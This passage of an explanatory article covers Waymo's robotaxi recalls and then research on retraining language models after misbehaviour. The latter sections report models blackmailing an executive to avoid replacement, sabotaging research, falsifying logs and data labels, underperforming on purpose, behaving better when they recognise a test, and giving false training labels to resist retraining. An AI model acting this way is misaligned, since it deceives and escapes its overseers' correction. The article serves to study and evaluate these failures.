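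Koopman also cites a district official who said that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, and concludes that people are easier to train than robotaxis. But if only about one person in 100 gets a ticket, most people would avoid a second one even if the first hadn't changed how they drive. The drop in the district's yearly violations is better evidence that enforcement works. The district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras in 2024, and School Transportation News reports that it now has a little over 7,000.

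The dispute over numbers reflects a disagreement about which failure rate matters. Waymo answered criticism of the violations partly by saying that its cars have one-twelfth as many pedestrian-injury crashes as human drivers. Koopman holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in every specific situation. By that standard, a good overall record does not excuse a known fault around school buses.

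The overall record is the better guide to whether robotaxis make a city safer, but not to whether they should operate near school buses before the fault is corrected, because Waymo could avoid the buses and keep nearly all of the safety benefit. Koopman suggests routing cars away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, which would limit the service much less than the eight-hour daily restriction the district had asked for.

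The number of violations per stopped bus, separated by software version and by whether a remote worker was involved, would settle most of these questions. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the necessary figures, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

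## Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a second repeated failure while regulators were still examining how its cars behaved around school buses. In the spring of 2026, several of its robotaxis drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo recalled the cars in June and changed their software, but more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, and it filed another recall in November.

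### The June recall

Waymo listed 13 events in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures, including improvements to how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

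On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger in one Bay Area car who said it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different corrections. Better perception would help a car that misses the cones, but not one that steers between them on purpose because it treats a merging truck as the greater danger. The passenger's account fits the second explanation, but it describes only one car. Waymo attributed the Phoenix events to unrecognised signs and did not divide the seven Bay Area events between the two causes. A wrong priority also led to the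 school-bus recall.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, all of which could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

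Waymo has not made public whether the update involved retraining. A trained network usually recognises cones and signs in camera images, so that part of the update probably involved some further training. Engineers could have changed the priorities and the speed by editing rules.

### The November recall

Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. According to federal documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave the total as 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure and was probably used by mistake.

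| | June recall (26E035) | November recall (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Events | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Stated defect | Car may enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it |
| Stated cause | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both | "Unusual circumstances", with no cause in press accounts |
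| Remedy | New software and operational changes | In development, with cars kept off freeways meanwhile |
| Status at the end of November | Installed by 29 June | Unfinished |

The event counts are a poor measure of whether the cars improved. Waymo's 13 spring events fell on three dates. Cars with the same software that reach the same row of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so seven events in one day may be one error repeated seven times. The counts also leave out how many closures the cars passed correctly.

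### Whether the June defect came back

In November, Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes after a correction meant to prevent this. On 5 November, for example, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It is unclear from the public record whether the same defect caused the November events.

The June correction may never have covered some arrangements of cones and signs, in which case the autumn cars would still have had the old weakness when they met one. The correction may instead have worked at first, until a later software release undid part of it. The August 2025 update that led to the school-bus recall had a similar side effect. Or the sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not include, may have had its own problem. Press accounts do not divide the 11 events by generation.

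The timing is weak evidence that the software, or where the cars drove, changed around the end of September. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the November count starts on 1 October, 14 weeks later. Eleven events then occurred in less than six weeks. If the June correction had simply failed, there would probably have been some events in July or August. But Waymo may have reviewed only the period from October, and its cars may have driven few freeway miles over the summer.

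Freeway service had grown. Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides in Texas when ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) appeared in June. By November, Austin was one of five areas with freeway rides, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). More freeway driving means more encounters with closures, so the number of events could rise even if the cars handled each closure as well as before.

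An incident on 6 November looks more like a new form of the problem. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The June update had improved how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they might be in a construction zone. A car on an open freeway would not meet that condition, so this part of the update might not have helped even if it worked as designed. It is unclear whether Waymo's count of closed-lane incidents includes this one.

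Waymo could probably answer the question by running its July software on reconstructions of the autumn events. If that version also entered the closed lanes, the correction never covered those scenarios. If it stayed out, a later change brought the behaviour back.

### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people and equipment were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

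The department cited the autumn incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280 and noted that they came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May events. It therefore treated the new incidents as evidence that the earlier correction was inadequate. A regulator can reach that conclusion without knowing whether the software fault was the same, because road workers face the same danger either way.

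To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no timetable.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that the cars did not hit anything. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated their performance, which California's order did not require. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

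### Restriction as an alternative to retraining

A restriction works quickly, and it works even when engineers do not yet know why failures happen, as long as they know where. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events of 18 May. It took 29 days to start installing the corrected software and another 13 to finish. During those six weeks, the restriction protected road workers.

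A freeway ban reduces how often a car encounters a closed lane, ideally to zero, but it doesn't improve how the software handles one. If Waymo lifted the ban with the same software, the danger would return in full. The spring events show how the danger can return. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and lifted the restriction after taking operational measures against the kind of closure its cars had missed in Phoenix. In May, its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area.

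Restrictions can be narrower than a ban on a whole type of road. For a May 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. A narrow restriction disrupts service less for passengers but depends on identifying the dangerous conditions in advance. Waymo could, for instance, route its cars around every freeway closure on an official schedule, but that would not keep them out of a lane that a crew had closed ten minutes earlier after a crash.

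Keeping cars off freeways moves their trips to city streets, which have more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, and the trips may take longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car causes harm on 2 of every million freeway trips, including 0.5 from closed lanes, and on 3 of every million when it makes the same trips on city streets. The ban would remove the danger to road crews but raise the total from 2 to 3 per million. If the rate on city streets were below 2, the ban would lower the total. Judging whether a restriction makes a fleet safer therefore requires failure rates for both kinds of road.

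Waymo can keep learning while driverless trips are banned. Specialists can drive the freeways, record how the software would have handled each closure and take over when it makes a mistake. The recordings can supply both training data and held-out scenarios. But to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it meets, the car would have to meet about 3,000 without entering any, by the rule of three. Specialists can reach that number faster by seeking out roadworks, but the sample would then contain only the kinds of closure they chose to visit, and might still miss the unusual circumstances behind the November recall.

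### The recall for manual traffic control

On the day it filed the November freeway recall, Waymo filed another over how its cars behave at intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped as instructed, then drove on once it could no longer see the officer.

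A human driver would normally assume that an officer's instruction still applied after a passing vehicle hid the officer from view. Software needs some way to retain the instruction, either through a written rule or through a network that has learned to do so from examples of this situation. Waymo has not disclosed which approach it took.

Waymo completed this update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, so the filing put a finished change on the federal record and required no action from passengers. Waymo had no finished change to report for the closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways. This difference can be easy to miss because the two recalls cover the same 4,488 vehicles and have the same date. In the United States, "recall" can refer to a car that needs a new part, a car that received new software weeks ago or a car whose manufacturer is still looking for a solution.

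The cars had received the new software by 6 November, but that doesn't show that the update worked. Waymo had also finished installing the June freeway update, and its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Judging the manual-traffic correction would take many encounters with officers who disappear from view. These are probably rare on the road, but engineers could easily vary them in a simulator by changing how long the officer stays hidden, what blocks the view and whether the officer gives a different signal on reappearing.

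### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. In June, it similarly told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, notified regulators and chosen to file a recall. The recall was voluntary in the sense that the regulator did not order it. At the time of the school-bus recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that high standards include recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better.

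This defence has some merit. A company that files a recall over events in which nobody was hurt is acting on near misses, which is what safety engineers want. If filing brought only bad publicity, companies would have a reason to correct faults quietly, and outsiders would find it harder to trace what had changed. But the defence is more convincing for a first recall than for a second over the same behaviour. A normal safety process should also include finding out why the first correction was not enough.

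According to Waymo's latest published figures, its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of crashes that cause injury is 82% lower. The figures cover rider-only miles, driven without a specialist at the wheel. The comparisons are Waymo's own, but even a much smaller advantage would be important for public safety.

The figures are compatible with a repeated failure on freeways because closed-lane entries are rare and most of them end harmlessly. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo's cars covered, and the cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries. If each had carried a 5% chance of injuring somebody, the expected number of additional injury crashes would be

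24 × 0.05 = 1.2

and the reduction would still be about 82%. An average dominated by ordinary driving would hardly change whether Waymo corrected the fault or not. In fact, the 11 autumn events led to no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing at all to the crash figures.

For road workers, it is more useful to know how often Waymo's cars enter the closures they encounter, compared with how often human drivers do. People also drive into work zones, sometimes because they are drunk or looking at a phone, so Waymo's cars could do so more or less often than the average driver. The June filing omits the number of closures the cars passed safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

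Because the robotaxis share software, the danger to workers is more concentrated than an average per mile would show. If one robotaxi misreads the cones at a closure, the next may well do the same, and crews may face several cars in one shift before anyone at the company stops the fleet. The driver behind a distracted human who enters a closure will usually notice the cones.

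## Language models trained on scenarios in which they misbehaved

Developers of language models have published more about their corrections than Waymo has, including what they trained their models on and how often the models misbehaved before and after the training. They can measure the change because a written scenario can serve as a simulated accident.

A language model that works as an agent receives text and produces text. A tester can invent everything it receives, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), messages from people, and the results of the model's own actions, such as the contents of an inbox. When the model writes a command to send an email, the test software records the command and sends nothing. Because the model's output is partly random, the same scenario can end differently, so testers run it many times and count the harmful endings.

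Invented emails can reach a language model in the same form as real ones, so simulating them doesn't require anything like rebuilding a street from camera images. The simulation gap comes from the events in the scenario, which can look staged. A model can detect this and behave better than it would in real use.

### The blackmail scenario

The best-known scenario of this kind comes from *Agentic misalignment* (2025), for which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled email at a fictional company and was instructed to serve American interests. Emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared the new aims. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair. The testers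 ruled out the harmless options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached.

The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail in 100 runs. In the last column, Alex had no assigned goal, and the replacement had the same aims as Alex.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
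| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the testers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. A written rule against using personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so an instruction alone was not enough to correct the behavior.

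These rates do not estimate how often the models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The testers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, somewhat similar incident that was real. A maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision.

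### Training on near-copies, reasons and advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic trained the behaviour away. They think it arose because the earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools, so in an unfamiliar scenario the model relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about disobedient machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

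In most of the experiments, the researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in three "honeypots", which are tests that offer a tempting opportunity for serious wrongdoing. The model could blackmail an executive, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Before the new training, it misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the test in structure. They ran the model on these and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do harm. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. One likely reason is that the model already declined most of the time, so the training mainly repeated answers it would have given anyway.

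The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model had to learn to answer this way without them. The new answers were more likely to explain why the harmful action was wrong. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

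The third approach used a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disconnect more of the network without human approval. The model has no tools, and nobody is threatening to replace it.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
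|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, harmful answers removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The difficult advice set matched the larger set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

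The advice format alone was not enough. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of runs. The content of the answers therefore mattered more than how closely the scenarios resembled the test.

These experiments do not fully separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of other improvements in the answers. The added instructions also encouraged transparency and deference to human decisions, so the answers may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. The amount of data is less likely to explain the results, because Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

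To test whether the correction generalised, they used a broader automated assessment that they had kept separate from the training scenarios. Training on near-copies improved the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test less useful, because the model stops misbehaving on the test while similar faults remain elsewhere.

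Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

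Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm.

### Reasons and rules in other models

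Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why examples alone can teach the wrong lesson. They first trained two copies of a small model on different documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. One set explained it by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed this preference. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each copy applied to new subjects.

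The researchers then applied the method to tests based on Anthropic's scenarios. The models trained first on documents that explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and then on ordinary conversations that followed the same principles. For comparison, other copies skipped the documents and trained only on conversations that included written reasoning.

| Model | Original | Examples with reasoning | Explanatory documents, then examples |
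|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misbehaviour. With much more data, however, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero whether or not it had been trained on the documents. For that model, the explanations in the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the same five rules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted the rules to justify harm in 20% of cases after learning only the bare rules, 12% after learning more detailed rules and 2% after learning the rules with explanations of the values behind them.

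Training on rules can make behaviour worse. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-20b several kinds of character training and ran a slightly modified version of Anthropic's tests. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of samples. The rate rose to 6.5% after training on bare rules and 9.6% after training on what they call assigned rules. After training that grounded the rules in values, it was 3.7%, which was not reliably different from the original rate.

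A larger experiment found little benefit from documents alone. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and explained why, and another copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, both copies did about as well on average in tests of agents as a copy without this training. In a blackmail test, the copy trained on good behaviour did best, but even the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on neither.

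OpenAI's results may differ from Anthropic's because of the training that followed the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Li, Wichers and colleagues found that using documents and example conversations together worked much better than using either alone. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also report broad gains from practising good behaviour directly. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour also improved in subjects not used in training.

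### Training against covert rule-breaking

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to correct a wider range of behaviour. They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. An agent might falsify a log, or it might deliberately give wrong answers because a high score would prevent its release.

In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers wrote a short set of principles that prohibited covert actions and required the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a person when it could not comply. They trained the model with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read such principles and reason about them before acting. They wanted the model to apply the principles in situations it had not seen.

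To test this, other researchers independently built scenarios with different methods and purposes. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Another test used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, including requests that might lead a model to falsely claim it had fixed a piece of code.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
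| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold on scenarios unlike those used in training, which is strong evidence that the correction generalised across tests. Deception in the realistic chats fell only by about half. OpenAI cautions that the researchers measured the two differently, and it does not fully understand why deception fell less. One possible reason is that the trained models more often recognised that they were in a test.

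### Why recognising a test matters

Anthropic had earlier run a version of the blackmail test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test.

If a is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, the measured failure rate is

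measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where r₁ is the failure rate when the model recognises the test and r₂ is the rate when it does not. Suppose r₁ is 6.5%, r₂ is 55.1%, and training raises a from 50% to 90% without changing anything else. The measured rate falls from 30.8% to 11.4%. In real use, where the model believes the situation is real, it would still fail 55.1% of the time.

The two rates from Claude Opus 4 do not prove that recognising a test made the model behave better. The researchers did not choose which runs the model would consider real, and those runs may have differed from the rest in other ways. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

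OpenAI and Apollo edited the models' reasoning to check more directly whether recognising a test changed their behaviour. Covert actions increased when statements about being in a test were removed, and decreased when such statements were inserted. Recognising a test therefore affected the results, and OpenAI accepts that this could explain some of the improvement. The edits do not show how much of the thirtyfold reduction would remain in real use, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

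Safety training was only one source of this recognition. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks how often o3 mentioned being tested for alignment during its original training. The share of safety tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers suggest that thinking about how a task is graded is broadly useful for earning rewards.

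"Metagaming" here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. Between the end of that training and o3's release, metagaming in a log-falsification test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. More attention to grading does not always make a model look better. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

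Making tests more realistic does not always stop models from suspecting them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise in tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model given such a task can reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the emails are. The institute therefore checks both whether a model mentions a test unprompted and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked.

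### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic has tried to suppress a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Researchers record the network's internal activity for one prompt that describes a test and another that describes real use, then subtract the second from the first. The result is a direction in the network's activity, which they suppress while the model takes a safety test. If the model then behaves much worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

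When researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased moderately. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also reports that internal signs that the model recognised artificial scenarios grew stronger during training. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore removed some of the training it suspected of contributing to this, including everything that resembled the honeypots.

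According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to a similar level by the end of training. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test. Training a model to reason about difficult requests may thus improve its conduct and make that improvement harder to measure.

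Suppressing recognition had less effect on Opus 4.5. Its behaviour did not change in the research-sabotage and framing tests, and blackmail increased slightly under some of the interventions. Suppressing random features as a control did not increase blackmail. This is some evidence that the improvement in Opus 4.5 did not depend entirely on the model recognising that it was being tested. The evidence is incomplete because the intervention may have left some recognition in place, and because the researchers used somewhat different tests and directions for the two models.

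Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. But Anthropic no longer relies on these scenarios as its main evidence. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often mentioned that it was in a test, and the company expected that it also recognised tests when it did not say so.

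### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models misbehave less often in several tests, but evaluators have become less willing to draw conclusions from these results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. The evaluator was probably Apollo, which declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, though the effect on its behaviour was modest so far.

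In a September example from Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51% of Astra's samples mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days to examine the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

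Recognition that the model put into words cannot account for the whole drop. If Astra mentioned a test in 51% of the labelling runs and every falsification happened in the other 49%, its failure rate in those runs would be

0.17 / 0.49 ≈ 0.35%,

still about a hundredth of Sol's rate. To explain the drop by recognition alone, one has to assume that Astra also recognised the test in nearly all the runs where it did not mention one. This is possible, and counting mentions cannot rule it out. The comparison also does not isolate corrective training, since Astra and Sol differ in more than how their developers corrected this behaviour.

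Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon showed the same combination in October. In Apollo's tests, it misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested significantly more often, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement.

Researchers can also test a correction by looking for failures in situations far from the original scenario. Lynch and colleagues did this by placing models from several developers in new simulated situations. Some models secretly changed a research project they objected to, helped a company founder conceal fraud, or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adapted them to particular models, so the results cannot be used to rank the models or estimate how common such behaviour is in real use.

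One of these failures could affect retraining itself. Developers often have one model label another's answers as good or bad examples for training. Several Claude models knowingly gave false labels when true ones would have trained a future model to stop refusing requests that the labelling model considered wrong. They did this much less often when the researchers reversed the label's stated consequence but kept the same transcript. Developers who use such a model to prepare corrective data would need to check its labels independently.

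It is unclear whether training against blackmail contributed to any of these failures, because all the Claude models in the comparison came after Anthropic began correcting the blackmail behaviour. Running older versions through the new scenarios, as in CRASH, would help settle this.

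## Narrow training that changes a language model's behaviour broadly

Claude Sonnet 4 nearly stopped misbehaving in the blackmail tests after training on advice about very different dilemmas. Bad behaviour can also spread from a small set of flawed examples to subjects they don't cover. Retraining a model after an incident may therefore correct faults besides the original one, or add new ones that nobody thinks to test for.

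### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained several language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the models also praised the Nazis, and when a user complained about their husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

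A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. Betley and colleagues trained a model on data that contained only code, and it then showed misaligned behaviour that was absent from the data. They therefore called this effect emergent misalignment.

GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. A quick check could easily miss the change, because at a rate of 5.9%, ten answers would all look normal 54% of the time.

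Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One contained secure code written for the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect. It seems to matter that the model learned to give insecure code to people who had not asked for it.

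Quanta reports that the models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models trained to accept harmful requests, so the effect is not just a loss of refusals.

The strength of the effect depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Training on bad advice seems to cause a stronger effect than training on insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on bad advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers were acceptable.

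### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which is a problem for checking training data because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

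The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training, and raised each one to see how the model's answers changed. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

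Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. In their account, later training on insecure code favours any change that makes the model more likely to write such code. One such change is to strengthen a malicious character, which also gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as a user's husband.

The same idea can explain the control in which the user asks for flawed code for teaching. Suppose a malicious persona would put a flaw in 90% of its code and a helpful one in 5%. The malicious persona is then 18 times as likely to produce a flawed example, so each such example favours it. If the user has asked for flawed code, the helpful persona would also supply it, so the example favours neither. Training does not carry out this calculation, but it strengthens whatever predicts the examples well.

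Later work supports parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that, in several other models, harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, mockery and role-play and weakened those for refusal and empathy. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a finding that a broadly misaligned model fits the narrow training data more easily than one that misbehaves only on the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while clearly preserving good behaviour elsewhere.

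Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes a different explanation, that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the model before it was trained to act as an assistant, the assistant version, and a version further trained on insecure code. The assistant version gave a very low probability to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, in very similar patterns.

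Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. But the version without safety training had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so it had some good behaviour to lose. Both explanations could also be true, since assistant training may suppress malicious characters that bad data later brings back. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

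### Reversing the effect with good data

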